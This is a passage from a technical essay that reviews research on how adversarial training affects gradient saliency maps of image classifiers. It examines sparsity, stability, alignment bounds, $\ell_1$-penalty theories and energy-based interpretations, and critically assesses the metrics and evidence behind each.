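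| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini index (higher = sparser) | Relative output stability (lower = better) | Faithfulness (higher = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Standard | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
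| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index measures how unequally a map distributes importance among the pixels. It is 0 if all pixels have the same importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. Adversarial training raised the index a lot on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNette.

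The ImageNette result is the hardest to interpret, because the adversarially trained network there is barely robust. Its training budget was only 1/255, one grey level out of 255, which may be too small to change the maps much. But Itazuri and colleagues used a slightly larger budget on the full ImageNet and got far better resistance to attack for a much smaller loss of accuracy. Adversarial training therefore seems to have worked poorly on ImageNette, and if so, we can learn little about robust networks from these maps.

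For CIFAR-10, by contrast, the reported accuracy under attack is surprisingly high. It exceeds that of Mądry and colleagues, even though the stated perturbation budget, 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1, is about three times theirs. The two tests were probably not comparable.

### Steadier or less steady?

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways and got opposite results. For input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise to an image, checked that the prediction stayed the same, and compared the two maps using the similarity measure SSIM. The standard networks' maps changed quickly as the noise increased. The robust networks' maps changed less on all three datasets, and the smoothed networks' maps changed least.

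This fits the idea that robust training makes the gradient more stable, but random noise is much milder than an attack on the map, so the result doesn't show that a robust network's map would have stayed on the lorry under attack. SSIM also counts two patches as similar when both are nearly blank, because the small constant $C$ then dominates its formula. Sparser maps have more blank patches, which alone may explain some of the improvement.

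Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits. For a map $\phi$ and logits $z$, relative output stability (ROS) is

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map changed a lot although the logits changed little. Adversarial training made ROS worse on every dataset, by 19% on FMNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNette. It got worse for integrated gradients too, though on ImageNette only from 5.56 to 5.60. Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off: the robust networks' maps are sparser and withstand noise better, but they can fluctuate when the output barely moves.

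The robust network's worse ROS may come from the formula rather than from a less steady map. Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's output steady, which makes the denominator smaller and the ratio larger. Suppose that under some perturbation a standard network's map changes by 50% and its logits by 5, while a robust network's map changes by 20% and its logits by 1. The robust network has the steadier map, but its ratio is 0.2 and the standard network's is 0.1. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. A sparse map has many pixels near zero, and tiny changes in them can raise the measure. The worse ROS therefore doesn't establish that a person would see the robust network's map change more.

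### Faithfulness and smoothing

The faithfulness test, ROAD, removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and replaces them with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, to keep the image from looking too unnatural. If the network's output drops quickly, the map has identified pixels that the output depends on. Adversarial training changed the ROAD score for plain gradients very little. The score rose slightly on CIFAR-10, fell slightly on FMNIST and stayed the same on ImageNette. Integrated gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

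On FMNIST, the plain gradient maps became much sparser but no more faithful by this test. The gains that did appear are hard to attribute to the maps, because the networks differ too. A network that still classifies images well after pixels are filled in will get a low score however good its map is.

The smoothing block is a small addition to the network that blurs each grid of features with a Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred grids with learnt weights, and adds the result to the unblurred features. This is meant to damp rapid local variation in the features before it reaches the gradient. The block kept nearly all of the sparsity. It recovered about two thirds of the lost ROS on FMNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10 (2.54 instead of 2.55). ROS did not return to the standard network's value on any dataset.

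The block's position also mattered. Without a block, ROS on CIFAR-10 was 0.22 worse than the standard network's. It was 0.21 worse with the block after the first stage of the network, and 0.23 and 0.24 worse with the block after the second and third, so the block didn't help in the later positions. Median filters did better than Gaussian ones for plain gradients on FMNIST and ImageNette, where they brought ROS below the standard network's, but clearly worse for integrated gradients on FMNIST. Smoothing may well be useful, but the filter and its position seem to need tuning for each dataset and kind of map.

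### What 65 viewers preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw maps from all three networks for ten FMNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for the standard network, 2.99 for the robust one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. Their trust in the classification, given the map, averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order.

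When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% the robust network's and 15% the standard network's. Some described the robust network's maps as "sharper but incomplete" and complained that they left out structure around the object, which is relevant to the expectation that such maps trace outlines.

The study shows convincingly that people like these maps better. It can't show that the maps are more accurate, since the students couldn't tell what the networks had actually used. The students also trusted the standard networks' classifications least, even though those networks are right about ten percentage points more often than the robust ones on unaltered images.

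### Perturbations large enough to see

The perturbations so far have been small enough for the image to look much the same. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with $\ell_2$ budgets of 4.7 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Restricted ImageNet, about 15 and 40 times those used in training. They started each run from a test image and tried to move it away from its true class, without choosing a target class.

For a standard network, the altered image looked like the original with noise on it. For a robust network, it often looked like a member of a different class. When the researchers gradually blended the original image into the altered one, the images in between also looked plausible, somewhat like those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training against a second network. They conjecture that the resemblance arises because adversarial training and GAN training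 both involve a min-max problem, but they don't test this.

These images are closely related to the gradient pictures. A gradient map shows the direction of a single step of the attack, and a large perturbation is what accumulates over many steps. The formula for the loss gradient explains why another class appears even though nobody asked for one. At first the steps mainly lower the true class's logit. As some competing class $c$ gains probability, its gradient gets more weight, and once $P_c$ is close to 1 the loss gradient is approximately

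$$\nabla L\approx\nabla S_c-\nabla S_y.$$

From then on, each step removes features the network uses to identify the true class and adds features it uses to identify $c$. The image starts to look like $c$ if the network is sensitive to features that people also recognise. If it is sensitive to faint patterns spread over many pixels instead, its prediction changes just as surely, but people see noise.

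The large perturbations are in one respect better evidence of what a network has learnt than the gradient maps. A gradient map of a dog may contain the dog's contours simply because the photograph does, as the tests with random weights showed. But when a perturbation adds features of another animal to the picture of a dog, those features can't have come from the original photograph, so the network must have learnt something about how the other animal looks. Tsipras and colleagues also conclude that the robust networks aren't robust merely because their gradients are useless to attackers, since following these gradients does eventually change what the image shows.

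The evidence is again visual, consisting of example images with no count of how often people recognised the new class. The perturbations are also much larger than those the networks were trained to resist. A convincing new class does not mean that the network draws outlines, because the attack can make a dog look more like a bird by adding feathers or by changing its silhouette.

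## Why would training against perturbations make the gradient resemble the image?

The adversarial training objective does not mention saliency maps, but there are two mathematical accounts of why the training changes them. One relates how far an attacker must move an image to change its classification to how similar the image is to its gradient. The other treats the attack as a penalty on the gradient, which is lowest when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. Both are exact for linear classifiers, but it is unclear how much of either holds for deep networks.

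### Distance to the boundary

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at an image $x$ as the Euclidean length of the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. This length, $\rho(x)$, is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

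For a linear classifier, let the score be $\langle x, z\rangle = \sum_i x_i z_i$, and let its sign decide between two classes. To flip the answer, a change $e$ must move the score by at least $|\langle x, z\rangle|$. A change of length $\|e\|$ moves it by at most $\|e\|\,\|z\|$, and only if $e$ lies along $z$. The shortest successful change therefore has length

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}.$$

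The gradient of the score is $z$ itself, so the right-hand side compares the image with its own saliency map. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment and define it for any differentiable score $\Psi$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}.$$

The alignment between an image and its gradient equals the length of the image, treated as a vector, times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two. For a given image, alignment is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image. Making every gradient value ten times smaller doesn't change it.

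Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, and so has length 5. A classifier with weights (4, 3) gives it a score of 12 + 12 = 24. These weights also have length 5, so the image is 24/5 = 4.8 from the decision boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 3 and a distance of 3. Both put the image in the same class, but the one whose weights look more like the image is harder to fool. The largest distance a linear classifier of this kind can achieve is 5, which requires weights proportional to (3, 4).

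This explanation is neat for one image, but a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so that gradient can't resemble each of a thousand different birds. The explanation matters for photographs only if it extends to networks whose gradient changes with the image.

### What biases do to the equality

The result for linear functions extends to some neural networks. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that units usually add to their inputs), doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the activity of every unit and therefore every logit. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, $\Psi(x) = \langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$, as for a linear function, although the gradient may differ between images.

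With more than two classes, an attacker only has to close the gap between the winning logit and the easiest rival. Etmann and colleagues therefore replace the score by the lead $D_j = \Psi^i - \Psi^j$ of the predicted class $i$ over each rival class $j$. They also assume that the network stays linear all the way to the boundary. The smallest distance over all rivals is then the linearised robustness

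$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j} \frac{D_j(x)}{\|\nabla D_j(x)\|}.$$

In a network without biases, this equals the alignment of the map for the difference between the two logits, which they write $\alpha^\dagger$.

Most networks do have biases, and these break the equality. Each logit becomes

$$\Psi^i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x \Psi^i(x)\rangle + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial \Psi^i(x)}{\partial b_k},$$

and the second term is invisible in the saliency map. If the classifier with weights (4, 3) also has a bias of −20, the score of the image (3, 4) falls from 24 to 4 and the distance to the boundary from 4.8 to 0.8. The map and the alignment stay exactly as they were. With a bias of +20, the distance would be 8.8.

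What remains is an inequality. If $\beta^\dagger$ is the difference between the bias terms of the two logits and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the logit difference, then

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

A network with small bias terms can be very robust only if its gradient is well aligned with the image. But a map can look like the image even when a small change to the input changes the predicted class, as the example with a bias of −20 shows. People usually plot only the gradient of the predicted class, which adds another error term that grows with the angle between that gradient and $g^\dagger$.

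Even without biases, the inequality requires very little alignment between a photograph and its saliency map. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If a typical number is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has a length of about 194. A distance of 1, the $\ell_2$ budget that Tsipras and colleagues used for Restricted ImageNet, then requires a cosine of only 1/194, or about 0.005. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about half that. A gradient could satisfy the inequality and still be within a third of a degree of perpendicular to the image, so the inequality can't by itself explain why people recognise an animal in the map.

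### Digits agree, photographs only on average

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks of varying robustness. They penalised large input gradients rather than using adversarial training, by adding $\lambda\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss $L$, and varied $\lambda$. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven values of $\lambda$. Alignment doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the penalty doesn't raise alignment merely by shrinking the gradient.

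For each network, 1,000 validation images were attacked in three ways to measure how far each image had to move to change the network's prediction. On ImageNet, the median alignment between image and gradient rose with the median robustness for all three attacks. On MNIST it also rose, but levelled off among the most robust networks.

Comparing individual images within one network gave different results. On MNIST, images further from the decision boundary had better aligned maps, with a high correlation. On ImageNet, none of the networks showed a visible correlation. The linearised robustness closely tracked the distances that the strongest attack found on both datasets, so a poor estimate of distance does not explain the missing correlation on ImageNet.

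The medians can rise together even if the individual values are unrelated. On ImageNet, the inner product between image and gradient was negative about as often as it was positive, with a median near zero. Alignment uses the absolute value, so a higher median means only that the inner products had spread further from zero in both directions. For roughly half the photographs, the gradient was slightly closer to a negative of the picture than to the picture. A viewer may still recognise the object in such a map, but in a linear classifier without a bias the inner product is the score, so its sign could hardly be split evenly between positive and negative.

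Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' non-linearity. ImageNet is a hard problem, and a network that solves it will be far from linear. As the penalty increased on ImageNet, the alignment term grew from under 55% of the inequality's right-hand side to almost 85%, and they conjecture that the penalty pushes the networks towards the linear case. On MNIST, by contrast, the part of the logit difference that depends on the gradient made up nearly all of it until the median distance reached about 2.4, then dropped below half. The alignment stopped rising at about the same point.

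The theory works well on digits, where the whole image is one or two pen strokes. For photographs, the evidence is a trend across seven versions of one pretrained network. This supports a correlation between robustness and alignment, but doesn't establish that the distance to the decision boundary affects the saliency map of a given photograph.

### A well-aligned map need not be a readable one

Alignment is a convenient proxy for what viewers notice, but Etmann and colleagues warn against equating it with interpretability. In an MNIST digit, black pixels have the value zero and contribute nothing to the inner product. Suppose a network recognises a 3 partly by the gap on its left, which an 8 would fill. Marking this gap makes a saliency map more informative but lowers its alignment, because the marked pixels increase the denominator without adding to the numerator.

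The measure also depends on how one encodes the pixels. Subtracting 3 from both pixels of the image (3, 4) gives (0, 1). A classifier with weights (4, 3) and a bias of 21 gives the new image the same score as the old classifier gave the old one. The distance to the boundary is still 4.8, but the alignment has fallen to 3/5 = 0.6. Researchers routinely shift and rescale pixel values before training, so alignments from differently prepared data aren't comparable.

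Alignment is highest when the gradient is a copy of the image, rather than an outline of it. For example, suppose an image shows a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background of 28 by 28. A gradient that fills in the whole square has an alignment of 10, the maximum, while one that marks only the 36 pixels along the square's border has an alignment of 36/6 = 6. Random values of ±1 over the whole image would typically give about 0.3, so alignment separates both maps from noise. If robustness worked only through alignment, we would expect robust networks' maps to look like faint copies of the image rather than outlines.

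### The same image under a different budget

The distances above are Euclidean, but many of the robust networks in this literature were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For these attacks, the distance to a linear boundary is the score divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, as in the four-pixel example, instead of by their Euclidean length. For the image (3, 4), the weights (4, 3) now give a distance of 24/7, or about 3.4, and the weights (1, 0) still give 3. The best possible weights are (0, 1), which give 4.

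The best gradient against a Euclidean attacker copies the image, but the best gradient against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker puts all its weight on the brightest pixel. Each additional pixel the classifier uses gives the attacker another place to do damage, so using it helps only if the pixel is informative enough. The second account builds on this idea and predicts sparse maps, in which a few pixels have nearly all the importance.

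### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off between accuracy and robustness using an artificial dataset that also illustrates the mechanism here. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and $d$ weak features. The strong feature equals $y$ with a probability of 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

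Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if it falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, so a classifier that averages the weak features is right about 99.9% of the time. Ignoring them in favour of the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time, would lower accuracy.

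An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features then almost always has the wrong sign, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Each change is tiny compared with the features' standard deviation of 1. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that relies on it alone stays 95% accurate.

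Adversarial training finds this second classifier. For a linear classifier and a standard loss (the hinge loss, which is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of 1), the training problem without its usual penalty on large weights becomes

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)\right].$$

A weight of 1 on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin, but the attacker subtracts 0.06. The same weight on the strong feature adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attacker again subtracts 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the solution gives the weak features a weight of exactly zero. They also prove that without the attacker, and with the weak features' mean raised slightly to 0.04, training gives the weak features combined at least as much weight as the strong feature.

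If each feature were a pixel, the averaging classifier's gradient map would be a faint, even grey over 10,000 pixels, and the robust classifier's would be one bright dot on black. The two classifiers use different pixels and each map would show this faithfully, so the standard map would not be a noisy version of the robust one.

For handwritten fives and sevens, a pixel should help a robust linear classifier only if its average agreement with the label is at least about $\varepsilon$, here 0.2. This explains why Tsipras and colleagues found that the robust classifier used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Some of the weaker pixels that the standard classifier used may have been correlated with the label only by chance, since in a finite training set even a useless pixel will usually agree with one label slightly more often than with the other. Tsipras and colleagues report that the absolute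 weights added up to 41.08 for the standard classifier and 13.69 for the robust one. These figures need some caution, because the same table gives the robust classifier a higher test accuracy under attack than without one, which could not happen if the attack were as strong as it should be.

They also trained a standard classifier on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For this simple task, robustness therefore seems to depend on which features the classifier uses, not on whether it was trained on attacks.

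In photographs, unlike in the toy data, hardly any single pixel is correlated with the label "bird", because a bird can be anywhere in the frame and in any colour. The strong features have to be patterns that the network computes from many pixels, and we can't tell from the toy data what such patterns look like.

### Adversarial training as feature pruning

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse how the pruning comes about during training. They consider one-layer networks with a loss of the form $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. This covers logistic regression as well as the hinge loss. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes the loss to

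$$g\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\right).$$

Here the $\ell_1$ norm is inside the loss, whereas ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation adds a fixed multiple of it to the loss. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, even under attack, $g$ is nearly flat at those examples, so the pressure to shrink the weights weakens.

Their main theorem describes a single training step. Take a group $S$ of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known, and let $a_S$ be their average strength, meaning their correlation with the label in the direction of their current weights. The average amount by which the step moves these weights away from zero, $\overline{\Delta}_S$, satisfies

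$$\overline{\Delta}_S \le \overline{g'}\,(a_S - \varepsilon),$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and never negative. If the features are weaker than $\varepsilon$, their weights shrink towards zero on average, and the weaker the features are, the faster this happens. In the toy data, the weak features have a strength of 0.03 against an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06, so their weights shrink. The strong feature has a strength of 0.90 and can keep its weight. In standard training $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the theorem forces weights to shrink only if they point the wrong way.

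This describes the average effect of a training step but not the final result of training. The independence condition also fits images poorly, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values even among pictures of the same class.

In one-layer networks, sparse weights produce sparse maps. Chalasani and colleagues show that integrated gradients divide the change in output among the features in proportion to $(x_i - u_i)\,w_i$, where $u$ is the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution. They also prove that, for these networks, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with an added penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty is the largest total attribution that integrated gradients give for the change in loss between an image and any other image within the perturbation budget. This notion of stability is narrower than the one people usually care about,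 which is whether the map for a class changes when the image changes.

They then used the Gini index to measure sparsity on three image datasets and two tabular ones, comparing adversarial training with standard training plus ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation of the weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients and lowered accuracy, relative to a standard network.

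| Dataset | Classifier | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | Accuracy lost, adversarial (%) | Accuracy lost, $\ell_1$ penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table) | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
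| Spambase (table) | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For logistic regression, penalizing the weights and adversarial training work about equally well, as expected if only the sparsity of the weights matters. In the deep networks, the penalty achieves very little, and adversarial training works much better. This is probably because a deep network's gradient involves a product of many layers' weights, and multiplying matrices with many zeros can easily produce a matrix with none. Adversarial training acts on the gradient directly. DeepSHAP, another way of dividing the output among the pixels, gave similar results on the two greyscale image datasets.

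The gains for images are modest. One reason may be that integrated gradients from a black baseline leave the map of an MNIST digit mostly empty no matter how the network is trained. Bhusal and colleagues later found much larger gains for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### A penalty on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm

Lunk and colleagues extend the argument to networks with a hidden layer. If a function $f$ is nearly linear within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise its value by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, as in the four-pixel example. Training against this attacker therefore resembles standard training with an added penalty on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm at each training image. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, the penalty is on the Euclidean norm instead.

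The choice of norm matters because penalising the $\ell_1$ norm favours sparse vectors, while penalising the Euclidean norm doesn't. The gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1.4 and 1. If both served the classifier equally well, training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker would favour the second, and training against an $\ell_2$ attacker would favour neither.

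To turn this into a theorem, Lunk and colleagues study an objective with three parts: the ordinary loss; $\varepsilon$ times a measure of how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction, per unit of budget; and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. At least along a subsequence, the trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

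$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm averaged over the data. The second measures the function's complexity, roughly by the size of the weights a network needs to produce it, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. In this limit, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy and only selects among equally good classifiers.

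They illustrate the tie-break with points in a plane. In a central square both labels are equally likely, so the data don't determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Standard training produced a very jagged boundary there. After $\ell_\infty$ training, long stretches of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there depended on only one coordinate. After $\ell_2$ training, the boundary was also much simpler than the standard one, but it ran roughly diagonally, so the gradient depended on both coordinates.

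The theorem's setting differs from that of the networks whose saliency maps people examine. It covers only two classes and networks with a single hidden layer. The perturbation budget shrinks to zero in the limit, while in practice it is fixed and the loss of accuracy can be large. The training objective matches Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training only for particular losses, which don't include the usual cross-entropy. The theorem also shows only that the trained networks' average output approaches the limit, which doesn't determine the gradient at any one image.

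A penalty on the gradient's average $\ell_1$ norm is lowest when the gradient is zero. Lunk and colleagues point out that it therefore favours functions that are flat at many images and have sparse gradients only near the decision boundary. Taken literally, the theorem implies that many confidently classified images would have blank maps rather than clear pictures of their contents.

### Does the sparsity appear in practice?

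Lunk and colleagues first tested networks of the type the theorem covers, with 4,096 hidden units, on the frogs and ships of CIFAR-10. They measured sparsity with Hoyer's index, which for a vector $v$ with $d$ entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

The index is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. For the four-pixel classifier with weights of ±0.5, it is (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The gradients of the standard networks had an average index of about 0.12, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and the variant objective raised it to 0.22. The variant thus behaves much like adversarial training, so the difference between them is less worrying.

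They then tested deep networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and publicly available ResNet-50s for ImageNet. When training allowed larger perturbations, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient fell and more of its entries lay below a fixed threshold. Both measures would also change if the whole gradient shrank, but Hoyer's index, a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on scale, rose too. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with small perturbations were about as accurate on unaltered images as the standard network but already had sparser gradients, so lower accuracy alone can't explain the difference. Five training runs with different random seeds gave almost the same results.

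The gradients are only approximately sparse. In the ImageNet network trained with a budget of 1/255, most gradient entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

If the $\ell_1$ norm is responsible for the sparsity, training against $\ell_2$ attacks should not make the gradients sparser. Lunk and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ budgets. Hoyer's index stayed about the same, falling slightly as the budget grew, although the networks became more robust and the $\ell_1$ norm of their gradients changed. Changing the amount of weight decay in standard training also had hardly any effect on the index. These results are good evidence that the sparsity comes from the shape of the $\ell_\infty$ budget and not from robustness in general.

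But the same result also shows that sparsity explains little about the contours. Tsipras and colleagues also got readable maps from networks trained with $\ell_2$ budgets, and Margeloiu and colleagues used only $\ell_2$ budgets in their work on skin lesions. If $\ell_2$ training makes maps readable without making them sparser, sparsity can't be the cause. Alignment is a more natural candidate for these networks because it is also Euclidean, though the weaknesses it showed on ImageNet remain.

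Lunk and colleagues also plotted maps for classes that weren't in the picture. For a photograph of a hummingbird, they computed the gradients of the logits for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's noisy ones. That structure can hardly come from a goldfish or a tennis ball, since the photograph contained neither. The theory applies to wrong classes only if they overlap enough with the right one in the data, which seems doubtful for hummingbirds and tennis balls.

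### Why neither account produces an outline

A sparse map need not follow an object. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a map that traces a bird's silhouette on a black background turns the silhouette into a scatter of dots, but leaves the map's $\ell_1$ norm, Gini index and Hoyer index unchanged. Shuffling the image and the map in the same way also leaves their alignment unchanged, so neither account depends on which pixels are neighbours.

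The penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm may even work against complete outlines. Suppose that both the beak and the tail identify a species, but the beak does so more reliably for the same change per pixel. The network can then keep the penalty small by relying on the beak and ignoring the tail, so the gradient highlights only the beak. This would fit the complaint of some viewers in Bhusal and colleagues' study that the robust networks' maps were sharper but incomplete.

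The contours must therefore have some other source. They may come from the convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels and produced edges in some maps even with random weights. They may also come from the structure of photographs themselves. The off-manifold account relies on this structure, since it distinguishes pixel changes that lead to another plausible photograph from those that lead away from all of them.

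## Do robust gradients point towards more natural images?

Almost every random arrangement of coloured pixels looks like television static. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, and researchers often model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Small steps along the surface lead to other plausible photographs, such as one with slightly different lighting or a head turned a little. The directions of these steps make up the tangent space. Steps away from the surface add static. According to the off-manifold account, a standard network is sensitive to many such unnatural changes, so its gradient looks like noise. Robust training removes much of this sensitivity, and the remaining gradient resembles a change that could occur in a photograph.

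### Two classifiers that agree on every natural image

Suppose that images have only two pixels, with values centred on zero, and that every natural image has the form $(t, 0.1t)$, where $t$ is positive for cats and negative for dogs. The manifold of natural images is then a line. A linear classifier with weights (1, 10) gives each natural image the score $t + t = 2t$. A classifier with weights (1.98, 0.198) also gives $2t$, up to rounding, so no test on natural images could distinguish the two.

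The two classifiers differ greatly under attack. The fragile one has weights (1, 10), whose length is about 10, so a change of length 0.2 is enough to make it label the cat (1, 0.1) a dog. The changed image is about (0.98, −0.10), which is off the line and doesn't look like a natural image. The classifier with weights (1.98, 0.198) mislabels the same cat only after a change of length 1, and the shortest such change moves the image along the line towards the dogs. The fragile classifier's gradient lies almost entirely along the second pixel, which hardly varies in natural images.

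### A density hidden in the logits

The data score makes "more natural" precise. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of images, the data score is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which a small change raises the probability fastest. A classifier doesn't compute $p(x)$, but *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) shows that one can read a density into its logits:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}}{Z},$$

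where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the softmax. The negative logarithm of $\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$ is the image's energy, so probable images have low energy. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the cat logit is also the score of the implied density of cat images. On this reading, a logit map shows how to turn the picture into a more probable picture of a cat.

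Ordinary training does not guarantee that the implied density is correct. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged. If a cat logit of 5 and a dog logit of 1 both rise by 10, the probability of "cat" is still 98.2%, but the implied density of the image is 22,000 times higher. The gradient of every logit also changes by $\nabla g$. If $g$ were the inner product of the image with a drawing of a star, a star would appear in the logit map of every photograph. It would not appear in the loss gradient, because $g$ cancels there. The problem therefore affects Bhusal and colleagues' logit maps but not Tsipras and colleagues' loss maps.

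The loss gradient has a different relation to the density. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) uses the identity

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x, c) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A change that makes the image more probable regardless of class cancels out on the right-hand side. The negative loss gradient therefore points towards images that are more typical of the class than of other classes, but these images need not be more natural. The same paper plots gradients of a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and describes them as highlighting shape. But the plots show only the 10% of pixel positions with the largest values, which would make many maps look cleaner.

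Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether a better implied density makes logit maps easier to read. They added a score-matching penalty to the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In its basic form, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{trace}\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\right\|^2\right],$$

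where $p_\theta$ is the network's implied density. It is low if real images lie near peaks of that density. The maps became more structured and explained the network better by their measures, while making the density worse had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. No attack took part in this training, so the experiment is decent evidence that the implied density affects how readable a map is. That adversarial training works in a similar way is only a conjecture of theirs.

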